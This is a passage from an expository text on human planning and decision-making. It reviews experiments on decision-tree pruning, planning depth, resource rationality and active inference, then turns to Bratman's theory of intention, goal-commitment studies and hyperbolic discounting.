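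Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, taught 46 volunteers to find their way around six boxes on a screen. Two moves led out of each box, always to the same places. Once the volunteers knew the map, each move also won or lost a fixed amount of money. The best move won 140 pence, most of the others won or lost 20 pence, and three lost a larger amount, which was 70 pence for one group, 100 for another and 140 for the third. In each round, players started from a random box and had to make between two and eight moves, trying to earn as much money as possible.

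Here is a small tree with payoffs of the same sizes:

| First move | Best second move | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Left: −70 | +140 | +70 |
| Right: −20 | +20 | 0 |

Somebody who looks to the end of both branches goes left. Huys and colleagues supposed instead that people sometimes stop thinking partway down a branch and count whatever lies beyond as zero. If k is the probability of stopping after a move, the value of a move becomes

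Q = immediate payoff + (1 − k) × value of the best continuation.

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.2 after an ordinary move but 0.6 after a large loss. Then left is worth −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14, and right is worth −20 + 0.8 × 20 = −4. This player goes right and ends up 70 pence poorer than if they had gone left. Huys and colleagues call this increase in k after a large loss "pruning".

A model that searched the whole tree predicted 77 percent of the volunteers' choices. The best model, which included pruning, predicted 91 percent. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves.

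Loss aversion alone doesn't explain the pruning well. The volunteers treated a large loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good. At that ratio, going left in the small tree above is still worth 42, and going right is worth −8. Losses would have to count 2.4 times as much as gains before the player turned right. Allowing for loss aversion also did not remove the evidence for pruning in the data, and adding it to the best model did not improve it.

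Pruning is a sensible way to save effort if it doesn't reduce winnings. It didn't in the group with the 140-pence loss, because some equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, the best route often included the loss, so people who pruned at the loss gave up money. Yet these groups pruned just as much as the first. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex triggered by the loss, regardless of what comes after it.

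In short sequences, though, the volunteers often accepted a large loss to reach the bigger gain that followed. They mostly failed to do so when the same part of the tree came later in a longer sequence. The reflex might also weaken with practice, since they had played only 24 rounds with money before the 24 that counted.

A second departure from forecasting occurred in one box, from which players could step to a neighbouring box that was often on the way to a big win. The step cost 20 pence, whereas the alternative paid 20 pence. With at least two moves left, the step was worthwhile, and people took it 90 percent of the time. With one move left, it could not lead to a big win, but people still took it about 40 percent of the time. They seem to have been drawn to the neighbouring box because moving there had led to wins before.

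In a follow-up, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found that people also break a long sequence into pieces, each with its own subgoal, and reuse pieces that have worked. The choice of subgoals was close to the best possible for saving effort, but people still pruned at large losses when it did them harm. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, work through an example with five moves. The best route passes through three large losses and collects the big win twice:

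−70 + 140 − 70 − 70 + 140 = 70

Most players took a route that earned 60 points, the second best of all the possible sequences. The best route begins with a loss, so a player who prunes hardly considers it. The route most players chose also has a higher total than the best route at the point where each first reaches the big win. Pruning and subgoals together therefore left these players only 10 points short of the best result.

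### Ignoring unlikely branches

None of those moves involved chance. *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 57 younger and 50 older adults played a game, steering a spaceship between planets three moves at a time. One kind of move always reached its target. The other, a jump, reached its target 90 percent of the time in some rounds and 50 percent in others. When a jump missed, the spaceship landed on one of the target's two neighbours.

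A full search three steps ahead has to consider four outcomes at each step, or 4³ = 64 branches. A player who assumes that every jump hits its target needs to consider only 2³ = 8. In simulations, this shortcut achieved the best possible performance when jumps were reliable and 89 percent of it when they were not. The participants' choices fitted the shortcut better than a full search. Participants, especially older adults, also looked fewer than three steps ahead, and they valued jumps less because they were uncertain.

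These players apparently gave a 5 percent chance no weight when deciding where a jump would take them, and ignoring it saved them seven-eighths of the work. This departs from linear weighting in the opposite direction from prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. The players had learned the odds by practice, so their behavior fits what Hertwig and colleagues found.

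### How deep people look

Researchers can use four-in-a-row to measure planning depth in a task closer to a real game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so nobody can search all of them.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of how people play a board game. The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three in a row with a free space, and adding them up with weights. It then looks ahead from whichever line of play seems best so far, drops lines that score badly, and repeats. To reproduce human mistakes, it adds random error to the scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. As people practice, their moves are better matched by a model that searches deeper and overlooks fewer patterns. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new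 games* reports an average of 636 rounds of expanding the tree for players with hours of experience, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. The paper proposes that people who are new to a game use a much shallower kind of simulation.

Those depths come from fitting the model, so they depend on the rest of the model being right. A player who recognises a strong pattern at once needs less search to find the same move. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* checks the model against nearly 11 million games that 1.2 million people played on a phone app. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that comparing the model with a neural network trained on human moves revealed players' habits that the model had missed, including a bias in opening moves.

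Chess researchers have faced the same uncertainty for decades. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. This suggests that stronger players recognise more rather than look further ahead. Later experiments found that time pressure hurts experts more than novices, which suggests that search matters too.

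People can adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles grouped by the minimum number of steps a person had to look ahead to solve them, from one to eight. In each group, people's first attempts best matched those of a simulated planner that looked ahead exactly that minimum number of steps, a pattern that a fixed limit of two or three steps would not produce.

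### Charging for thought

If looking further takes effort, stopping early may be the right thing to do. Resource rationality is the view that people choose well given the costs and limits of their own thinking. In its simplest form, a person thinks in whatever way maximises

E[utility of the plan chosen] − λ × E[number of thinking steps]

where λ is the cost of one step. Effort and outcomes have to share a scale for this subtraction to make sense, so the formula relies on the fourth feature more heavily than ordinary expected utility does.

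Suppose a player knows that one route is worth 5, while another is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, 5 or 10. The second is worth 0 on average, so without further thought she takes the first. Checking the second would change her choice only if it turned out to be worth 10, which happens one time in four and gains her 5. The check is worth 1.25 on average, so she should check only if she gives up less than that to do so.

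Deciding what to think about next is also a series of choices, so it can be written as a Markov decision process (MDP). The states are partly explored trees, and the actions are to examine one more position or to stop. Each examination reduces the total reward by λ, and stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best plan found so far. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe this approach and a method for testing it, in which people reveal their thinking by clicking.

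In one such experiment, players guided a cartoon spider along a web for three moves. The payoffs, each equally likely to be −10, −5, 5 or 10, were hidden until the player clicked on them, and each click took three seconds. Players scored within about one point of the best score achievable with the number of clicks they used, and about five points more than random clicking would have earned. About four in five clicks extended the route that looked best so far, much as in the optimal strategy.

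The researchers then varied where the large payoffs lay. When they were at the start of each path, the optimal strategy was to check all the first steps before going deeper. When they were at the end, it was to follow one path all the way down. Players changed their order of search accordingly. Once players could click anywhere, most began at the far end if the large payoffs were there. A model that always searches in the same order would not predict these changes. But clicking removes the burden on memory, and the experimenter imposed much of the cost of thinking in this task.

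Chess offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that in 12.5 million online games, players spent more time on positions where further search improved the best move more. This tendency was greater among stronger players.

Resource rationality works better as an as-if claim than as a process claim. The spider's web has 17 positions, but the problem of choosing what to click next has more than four billion states. Solving it exactly would take far more computation than the planning it is supposed to reduce, so if people come close to the solution, they must do so through rules of thumb or practice. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes one candidate method, which is to search for a while and then use remembered values for whatever lies beyond. That fits some of the pruning data, although Huys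 and colleagues found that using remembered values for unexplored branches did not improve their own model.

### Charging for departures from habit

Another version of the idea measures the cost of thinking by how far it moves a person from what she would have done anyway. Ortega and Lee (2018), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set it out as follows. Let p₀(x) be the probability of choosing x by habit and p(x) the probability after thinking. The agent chooses p to maximise

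Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how cheap it is to depart from habit. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x)) / Σ p₀(y)e^(βU(y))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the options y.

The traveller's bus is worth 76 and her taxi is worth 81. If she takes the taxi one day in five by habit, then with β at 0.1 she will take it with probability 0.29. With β at 1, the probability is 0.97, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Under ordinary expected utility, some single option is always at least as good as any mixture, so no one ever needs to choose at random. Adding the divergence cost usually makes a mixture the best policy.

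In the clicking model, a good thinker considers the cost λ when deciding whether to continue, whereas Ortega and Lee's agent does not reason about cost at all. It tries to maximise plain expected utility but runs out of resources, and to an observer the interrupted attempt looks like maximising the longer formula. The divergence also does not depend on how hard a problem is. An hour-long sum and a one-second glance at a sign have the same cost if they shift the traveller's choice from bus to taxi by the same amount.

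### Planning as inference

Solway and Botvinick propose that the brain has a model of how situations and actions lead to reward, and that it plans by running this model in reverse. The brain assumes that reward has occurred and works out which action would best explain it, much as one infers from wet pavement that it has rained.

We can rescale the traveller's utilities so that the worst outcome (paying for the taxi and missing the train) is 0 and the best (catching the train by bus) is 1, and treat each rescaled utility as the probability that a "reward" signal appears. The signal then has a probability of 91/115 ≈ 0.79 if she takes the bus and 96/115 ≈ 0.83 if she takes the taxi. If she starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the taxi a probability of 96/(96 + 91) ≈ 0.51 given the signal. This preference is weak, but she can apply the rule again with the result as her new starting point.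 After 86 rounds, the taxi's probability passes 99 percent.

The probability of the signal is expected utility on a different scale, so this procedure leads to the same choice as the formula. Someone who used it would still choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, but by a different process. The procedure also suggests that decisions between closely matched options should take longer. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's choices were captured by a model of this kind, where paths through a tree competed as noisy evidence built up.

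The match with expected utility depends on the signal's probability rising linearly with utility. If it rises exponentially instead, as e^(βU), and each action has only one possible result, a single application of Bayes' rule gives Ortega and Lee's formula. When results are uncertain, the exponential version favours gambles, because a small chance of a very good outcome raises the average disproportionately.

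Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats planning as inference but changes what the planner is after. The agent's preferences take the form of a probability distribution P(o) over the observations it expects to make if things go well. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes planning as computing an "expected free energy" for each policy π, with lower values being better. One common way to write it is

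G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[information gained about the state of the world]

The first term works like expected utility, with log P(o) as the utility of an observation. The second makes information valuable in itself, whereas in expected utility theory information is valuable only for what it adds to later decisions. A traveller already sitting on the last train gains nothing from learning whether the bus she didn't take was late, yet under active inference she can still have a reason to look it up. The two theories predict different behaviour here only if we settle beforehand that she doesn't simply enjoy knowing.

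In the active inference account of pruning, the planner drops a policy once it looks much worse than the best one found so far. Large losses should therefore be more likely to stop a search than moderate ones. Huys and colleagues found no such difference between losses of 70 and 140 pence, although both may have been large enough to trigger pruning.

### Can costs of thought excuse anything?

The earlier construction that made every policy optimal has a counterpart here. Whatever a person does, we can suppose that the thinking behind it took no effort and that any other thinking would have taken more effort than it was worth. On that assumption, a player who gave up 70 pence by turning back at a loss behaved optimally, because avoiding the effort of looking past the loss was worth more than 70 pence to her.

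The explanation that looking further ahead costs too much becomes testable once the cost has to stay the same across situations. If looking one step further costs this player more than 70 pence, she should not do it elsewhere for a gain of 50 pence, and a single puzzle in which she willingly did would refute the estimate. A cost fitted to one set of problems should also predict how far she searches in another.

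If the effort of thinking is fixed, people should also think more when they gain more from it. The clicking experiments support resource rationality on this point, since people searched where the large payoffs were. The pruning experiment counts against it, because people pruned no less when pruning lost them more money. A defender can answer that noticing when to stop pruning also takes thought, and that pruning is a reflex that serves people well outside the laboratory. This is plausible, but it implies that the reflex should fade with enough practice in a game where it loses money.

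Another test would be to show the total for every route on the screen, so that people had nothing left to search. Any avoidance caused by the effort of searching should then disappear. If people still turned back at the 70-pence loss, that effort could not be the reason.

The clicking experiments include a small example of rescuing a model by adding a parameter. When players could click in any order and the large payoffs might be anywhere, the optimal model assigned equal value to starting with the first or second step of a route. The players strongly preferred to start with the first, and 92 percent of the time they clicked on a position whose predecessor they had already seen, compared with 76 percent for the optimal model. Adding a preference for searching forwards improved the model's predictions considerably. The researchers suggested that people search this way because they find it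 harder to imagine a journey backwards. If so, people should also be slower and less accurate when they have to plan backwards. Without an independent test of this kind, the extra parameter only describes what the players did.

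## Choosing between two equal destinations

Forecasting games show how people search for a good sequence of moves, but they are less informative about what people do when a better goal turns up after they have picked one. People with the sixth feature, forward-looking choice, would not favor a goal just because they had already chosen it. This is hard to test in everyday life, because someone who sticks with a goal may simply like it better. Psychologists in Zhejiang and Los Angeles avoided this problem by offering people two equally good goals, like the two piles of hay in the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Their experiments drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention.

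### Bratman's theory of intention

On a common philosophical account, beliefs and desires are enough to explain what people do. For example, a man opens the fridge because he wants a drink and believes there is one inside. Expected utility theory represents these beliefs as probabilities and these desires as utilities. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that the account leaves out intentions, which he thought could not be reduced to beliefs and desires.

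*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) summarises a view on which a person's intentions, unlike their desires, should not conflict. A woman may want to spend Saturday at the coast and also in the mountains, but she can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she intends to go to the coast, the question is settled, and she can start planning the journey. Her intention also resists reconsideration. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) explains that it takes more contrary evidence to reopen such a question than it took to settle it.

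Plans can also be partial. Somebody may have decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and visit the Louvre afterwards, yet have no plans for next week. Bratman thought intentions were useful because people have little time to think and would otherwise have to start from scratch at every moment. Intentions also let other people, and a person's own future self, rely on what she will do. He thought intentions could be revised, since new information can be a good reason to plan again.

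An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows another difference between intention and desire. Tom wants his uncle dead and drives off to buy poison. On the way he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Tom's desire was only for his uncle's death, so he has got what he wanted. But he has not carried out his intention, because he intended to bring about that death by poisoning him.

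Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are enough to explain intention can reply that intending to go to the coast is just wanting that most and expecting to go. If so, the intention should disappear as soon as the mountains look better. If Bratman is right, it should last for a while after that. An experiment can test which prediction is correct.

### A drift off course

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 50 students used arrow keys to steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants stood equally far away, 8 to 12 steps from the start. Students were asked to reach either one in as few steps as possible, with a bonus for efficiency. The instructions did not mention intentions. Students also knew that at each step a drift had a 10 percent chance of pushing the figure into a neighbouring cell.

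The drifts were random for the first nine rounds. In the tenth, when the player first tried to move toward one restaurant and away from the other, the computer moved the figure one cell in the opposite direction instead. For example, a player seven steps from both restaurants who pressed the left arrow would expect to end up six steps from the left restaurant and eight from the right, but would end up eight steps from the left one and six from the right.

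Someone who cares only about eating soon should now turn right. But 35 of the 50 students carried on toward the restaurant they had first headed for, which took two extra steps. The researchers also ran 50 simulations of a planner that solves the task as a Markov decision process, with some random error in its moves, and none carried on toward the first restaurant. When asked afterwards, none of the students said they had noticed anything unusual about the last round.

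A few of the random drifts had a similar effect. In 14 rounds, a drift left the figure closer to the other restaurant, and people still went to the original one in 12 of them. In another 41 rounds, the drift left both restaurants equally far away. People kept to the original in 30 of these, whereas the simulated planner chose the two equally often. People also persisted more when they had taken more steps before showing which restaurant they were heading for, which fits the idea that a commitment takes time to form.

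Carelessness doesn't explain the result well. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues) reports that when the same laboratory repeated the experiment with 50 new people, 56 percent persisted with their original choice after the engineered drift. In the first nine rounds, the same people went to the wrong restaurant only 1.8 percent of the time, so they could evidently find the shorter route when it did not conflict with a choice they had already made.

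### Paths that close off a destination

Someone who has settled on one restaurant might also prefer to have the other out of reach. Ulysses similarly had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. To look for an everyday version of this, Cheng and colleagues added barriers to the grid so that players came to a crossroads with two equally short paths. One path led to a single restaurant, while the other still let the player reach either.

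The researchers varied how many steps players took before the crossroads. Twenty students played 240 of these rounds each, and 61 people then took part in an online replication. The table gives the share of choices for the path that closed off one restaurant:

| Steps before the crossroads | Laboratory | Online | Online control maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 34% | 45% |
| 1 | 44% | – | – |
| 2 | 65% | – | – |
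| 4 | 86% | 64% | 48% |
| 6 | 80% | – | – |

After four steps, most people took the path that closed off one restaurant. When they had no time to settle on a restaurant, they leaned toward the path that kept both available. In the laboratory, this early preference was small enough to be due to chance, but the online experiment confirmed it.

The control maps tested whether people simply liked a particular arrangement of barriers. The barriers stayed in place, but both restaurants moved outwards by one cell horizontally and one vertically, so both paths now led to either restaurant. On these maps, people who played online had no reliable preference.

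The crossroads result is weaker evidence against expected utility than the drift experiment, where students made a choice that the theory rules out if they cared only about steps and restaurants. When two options are exactly equal, the theory lets an agent choose between them in any way, so it allows the students' regular preference at the crossroads but doesn't explain it. The simulated planner showed no preference there because it breaks ties at random, which is an extra assumption. In principle, the open path might even be slightly better, since a drift could bring the other restaurant closer.

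The laboratory crossroads experiment also ended with a drift, which left the player equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of the 20 students went back to their original choice, compared with 11 of 20 simulations.

### Choosing the next goal early

If plans are partial, people may commit to a second goal before reaching the first. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a game like Pac-Man, in which 20 students collected as many dots as they could. There were always two dots on the screen. Whenever the player ate one, a new dot appeared elsewhere and the other stayed in place. A player who had already planned to go to the remaining dot next should favour it over the new one.

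When both dots were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 percent of the time. They also set off toward it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for a new dot. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, players went to the farther dot 17 percent of the time if it was the old one, but only 4 percent if it was the new one. Across all distances, the old dot's advantage was equivalent to being a little less than one step closer.

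The old dot had also been on the screen longer, so players might have started toward it faster just because they had more time to look at it, without having committed to a destination. Showing players in advance where the new dot would appear would help separate these explanations.

Partial planning of this kind may develop late. In *The development of commitment*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested 50 five- and six-year-olds on a sequential task and found that only the six-year-olds committed to partial plans. Among children of both ages, those who used proactive control more, directing their attention in advance, also committed more. This supports the view that keeping to a plan takes effort, even though adults do it without prompting.

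### Commitment before any investment

The players on the grid had already walked some way when the drift hit them, so the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting effort already spent influence a decision about the future, might explain why they persisted. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tested people who had not yet invested anything.

In an online task, adults read four stories, each about a pair of characters in trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones, and chose which to help. Helping meant doing a dull job, and one job was always longer, for instance 20 clicks instead of 5. One group saw both jobs before choosing and took the longer one in an average of 1.14 of the four stories. The other group chose first and then found that their choice came with the longer job. They could switch before doing any work, but they kept the longer job in an average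 of 2.89 stories.

Children aged four to six, who copied easy or difficult drawings instead of clicking, behaved almost identically to the adults, with averages of 1.14 and 2.81. Since a young child can see which drawing is harder, comparing the two jobs can't have been very difficult for adults.

Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is valuable as soon as a person adopts it, because she can use it to decide what to do and think about next. In two further experiments, some participants learned after choosing that someone else had already helped their character or that the problem had gone away. Adults who learned this kept the longer job in an average of 0.85 out of two stories, compared with 1.41 when the problem remained, and children showed a similar drop. So people didn't simply stick to their first choice, although they still kept the longer job about half the time when the problem no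 longer remained.

However, these goals involved helping someone, and a person who has chosen the lost kittens may feel that switching would let them down. If so, switching to the hungry kittens leads to a different outcome from choosing them at the start, and persistence could be compatible with expected utility. This explanation applies less well to the grid experiments, where the destinations were restaurants and switching wouldn't let anyone down.

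### Attention and momentum

Progress toward a goal is often a good reason to continue because less work remains, and a forward-looking planner will take that into account. To identify excessive persistence, researchers therefore need to know how much persistence would be best.

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 people filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn, players saw how much of each was available and chose one. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant throwing away the catch, and only a full net earned a reward. The quantities changed gradually but sometimes jumped or collapsed.

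One model simulated many possible futures and chose the catch likely to fill the net soonest. It predicted people's choices better than simpler rules did. Yet people abandoned a catch less readily than the model did, especially when the net was nearly full. As they made progress, they responded less to a rise in another catch. They also responded less to a collapse in their current catch, but that decline was smaller.

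Between turns, the researchers briefly flashed the three symbols on the screen and asked people where each had been. People remembered the position of the one they were collecting more accurately, though this had no effect on their winnings. People with a larger difference in memory also tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50. People may persist partly because they stop looking at the alternatives. In a separate group of 23 patients with brain damage, the five with damage to one area of the lower frontal lobe persisted less than the others and filled their nets faster.

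In that game, switching destroyed all progress, but in *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025), players could switch freely and return to a half-finished set later. They collected tokens of three kinds, and a set of seven earned ten points. In a typical block of 30 rounds, the cards for one kind yielded a token 80 percent of the time and the cards for the other two kinds 20 percent of the time. The kind with the 80 percent cards changed in the next block.

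Suppose a player has five car tokens and no hats when cars become scarce and hats become plentiful. She needs two more cars, which will take 2/0.2 = 10 rounds on average, or seven hats, which will take 7/0.8 = 8.75. She should switch to hats if she wants to finish a set as soon as possible. With six cars, she should keep collecting cars, because the last one will take only five rounds on average.

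Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a simulated agent that always pursues the set it expects to finish soonest. People favoured the set with the most progress more than this agent did, partly because they had to discover which kind had become plentiful, but the difference persisted into the second half of each block. They still responded to the odds, choosing the plentiful kind more often when its advantage was larger.

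Aenugu and O'Doherty propose momentum as the explanation, by analogy with mass times velocity. Progress builds up a goal's value, and some of that value remains after progress has slowed, so a player may keep collecting cars for a while after they have become scarce. Their model explained people's choices better than the alternatives they tried. Momentum can't be the full explanation, though, because the people who kept choosing the lost kittens had made no progress.

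### Acting for an imagined observer

Cheng and colleagues suspect that commitment has a social origin. People who hunt together need to know what their partners are pursuing, so it helps if each hunter visibly picks a target and sticks with it. Perhaps people learn to do this for others and then keep doing it when they are alone.

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, turned this idea into a model of the grid game. At first the player maximises reward with both restaurants in view. Meanwhile, an imagined observer uses Bayes' rule to infer from each move which restaurant the player wants. When the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, for instance 0.55 against 0.45, the player commits herself. She picks a restaurant at random in proportion to those probabilities and drops the other from her rewards. From then on, each move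 earns

r = r(goal) + α × P(next cell | her goal) / Σ P(next cell | goal)

where the sum runs over both restaurants. The second term rewards her for entering cells that only someone with her goal would enter, and α sets how much this matters.

Suppose she is heading for the left restaurant and reaches the crossroads. Someone with her goal would take each path half the time, but someone heading for the right restaurant would always take the open path. The fraction is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1 for the closed path and 0.5/(0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.33 for the open one, so she takes the closed path.

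The model closely matched the laboratory results at the crossroads, but the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to those five percentages. The drift at the end of that experiment was a better test because they had not used it for fitting. The model returned to its original restaurant in 90 percent of runs, close to the 95 percent of students who did. However, it doesn't explain the online result at zero steps, because people preferred the open path and the model favors neither path before a commitment is in place.

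After committing to a goal, the agent in the model still solves a Markov decision process. But the model departs from the seven features because the agent's rewards change when it picks a goal, and because the agent values how its path looks as well as where the path leads.

If people behave as though somebody is watching, a real companion might make them more committed. In the later study by Cheng and colleagues, groups of 50 played the drift game in four settings:

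| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Alongside another player (secretly a computer) | 88% |
| Alongside a real person | 92% |
| Alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% |

The second player didn't affect anyone's reward, and people were told this in the instructions. Even so, they usually avoided the restaurant the other player was heading for. The person with the book sat behind the player and took no part, yet affected persistence about as much as a second player did. Distraction doesn't seem to be the reason, because people in this group took no more unnecessary steps in the first nine rounds than people who were alone.

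Company clearly strengthens commitment, but this doesn't show that people imagine an observer when they are alone. The 56 percent who persisted in the private room may have had some other reason. The evidence about timing is also inconsistent. *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, an earlier conference abstract by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), reported that an outside observer made people commit sooner, but the later study found no difference in how quickly they revealed their choice.

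### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

Some psychologists explain persistence by dividing decisions into two phases. In their "Rubicon models", a person first compares possible goals, then stops comparing and plans only how to reach the chosen one. Holton and colleagues point out that a strict version can't explain how anybody gives up. They propose that people keep checking their current goal against a stored standard, such as the progress they would normally expect, without checking all the alternatives. Animals seem to do something similar when they leave a feeding ground whose yield has fallen below the average elsewhere. Checking goals this way would explain why people in the fishing game remained more sensitive to a collapse in their own catch than to a rise in another.

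Holton and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people tended to choose goals by repeating choices that had been rewarded before, but planned ahead to reach those goals. Such people would use model-free learning to choose a goal and model-based planning to reach it. They might pick a favourite recipe out of habit, then carefully work out which shops to visit for the ingredients.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to criticise this sharp division, especially Bratman's version. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and turns a person's attention from ends to means. The abstract defines planning as the simulation by which a model-based learner looks ahead. On that definition, planning is deliberation, so intentions can't come before it. An agent also selects its ends and means together, because it evaluates an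 end by simulating the steps toward it. The abstract cites people's choices in multi-stage games like the two-step task as evidence.

The criticism is right about many first choices, because it is hard to know whether a weekend at the coast is worth it without thinking about the journey. But the two-step task shows how people make a choice, and Bratman's claim about reconsideration concerns what happens after they have made one. In the drift experiment, the simulated planner evaluated ends and means together at every step and never persisted as people did.

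Reinforcement learning can produce persistence by other means. An agent can choose a whole routine, called an option, and follow it until some condition ends it. An agent that ran the option "go to the left restaurant" until it arrived would ignore the drift. It would then have something very much like an intention, a choice that guides its later moves and that it doesn't reconsider on the way. In many versions, though, an option is a fixed series of habits, whereas people readily change their methods while keeping their goal. Holton and colleagues give the example of a cook who finds no lasagne sheets at the usual shop and drives across town for some, without considering a different dinner.

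### Persistence as a policy

Holton and colleagues think that much of this apparent stubbornness is useful outside the laboratory. A person with a settled goal can ignore most of what is around her and plan only for that goal, and she is less likely to give in to a temptation she would later regret. Goals also motivate people when the real benefits are remote. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may take up a sport for exercise or company, but once the game is under way they want to win. Trying to score gives a player something to do from one second to the next, which a general wish to be healthy does not.

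Expected utility could therefore be defended by supposing that people choose policies by their expected results, including the effort of thinking, and then follow them without recalculating at each step. The grid experiment allows a rough estimate of how much extra walking such a policy would cause. In 450 rounds with random drifts, only 14 drifts left a player closer to the other restaurant. If persisting added two steps each time, a player who never reconsidered would walk on average 28/450 ≈ 0.06 extra steps per round. Never checking is the better policy unless checking is almost effortless, and the 35 students who persisted were following it in a round that the experimenters had rigged.

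Even if that is right, the process claim doesn't hold for the moments after the drift. A student who follows the policy isn't comparing the expected utilities of two restaurants, and her next move depends on where she was heading as well as where she stands. The policy itself can still be forward-looking if she adopted it for its likely results.

Saving effort doesn't explain everything people did. Those who chose between the kittens didn't have to check anything, since the researchers showed them both jobs and asked whether they wanted to switch. A policy of not reconsidering also gives players no reason to close off the other restaurant, because they can keep going on the open path. Closing it off might save them the effort of ignoring a distracting alternative, but they have to spend effort tracing both paths to find out which one is closed.

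Another option is to keep the usual calculation and add a fixed penalty for changing goals. The two games by Cheng and colleagues allow a rough test. In the dot game, the old dot's advantage was worth less than one step. With a penalty of that size, only about a third of people in the restaurant game should have accepted two extra steps after the drift, but 70 percent did. The players may have been more committed to a restaurant they were already walking toward than to a dot they were only going to visit next. If so, the penalty depends on how firmly a person has settled on a goal, which is hard to specify without something like Bratman's notion of intention.

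Holton and colleagues make predictions that could make the policy defence more specific. If stable goals save thought, people should persist more when there are many alternatives or when information about them is hard to get. If stable goals protect against temptation, people should persist more where they expect to be tempted. And if goals supply motivation, people should persist more with goals that have abstract benefits, such as climbing a mountain, than with goals like getting a meal. Whether people adjust their persistence in these ways is still an open question.

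## Keeping a resolution

The players who walked on to their first restaurant may just have been avoiding the effort of thinking again. A harder case is someone who does think again, finds that she would now rather do something else, and keeps to her plan anyway. Her choice conflicts with the sixth feature, forward-looking choice, which gives a past decision no weight of its own. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such a choice is irrational. This matters for expected utility theory because one of the main arguments for the independence axiom assumes that rational choice is forward-looking.

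### A second beer

Bruxvoort's *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) discusses Bratman's example of Ann, who likes a beer with dinner and a good book afterwards but can't concentrate on reading after more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. Once she has finished the first beer, she briefly prefers to have a second, though the wish isn't a compulsion.

Hyperbolic discounting offers one explanation. On this account, the present value of a reward is

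V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 per hour, the second beer is worth 60 at seven o'clock, and the book is worth 100 at eight.

| Time | Second beer | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Five o'clock | 60/(1 + 2) = 20 | 100/(1 + 3) = 25 |
| Seven o'clock | 60/(1 + 0) = 60 | 100/(1 + 1) = 50 |

Ann prefers the book until half past six, when both are worth 40, and the beer after that, though she has learned nothing new. If she discounted at a constant rate, say by half for every hour of delay, the beer would be worth 15 and the book 12.5 at five, and the beer 60 and the book 50 at seven. She would prefer the beer throughout, so her plan would not change.

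Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved generally that if people discount rewards by how far off they are, only a constant rate guarantees that they will later want to follow the plans they make now. Experiments find reversals like Ann's. In a 1995 study by Kirby and Herrnstein, people took the smaller of two rewards when it was immediate, but the larger when both were delayed. Gul and Pesendorfer, who cite the study, think temptation can explain this without any change in preferences over time, so a reversal isn't proof of hyperbolic discounting.

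Strotz described three ways of planning in such a situation. Suppose Ann would rather drink no beer at all than lose her evening's reading.

- The naive planner doesn't foresee the change. She orders one beer, intending to stop, and then has another.
- The precommitted planner removes the later option, for instance by bringing only enough money for one beer. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thought people would do this sort of thing more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.
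- The sophisticated planner can't bind herself, so she predicts what she will do and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. Knowing that one beer leads to two, Ann orders none.

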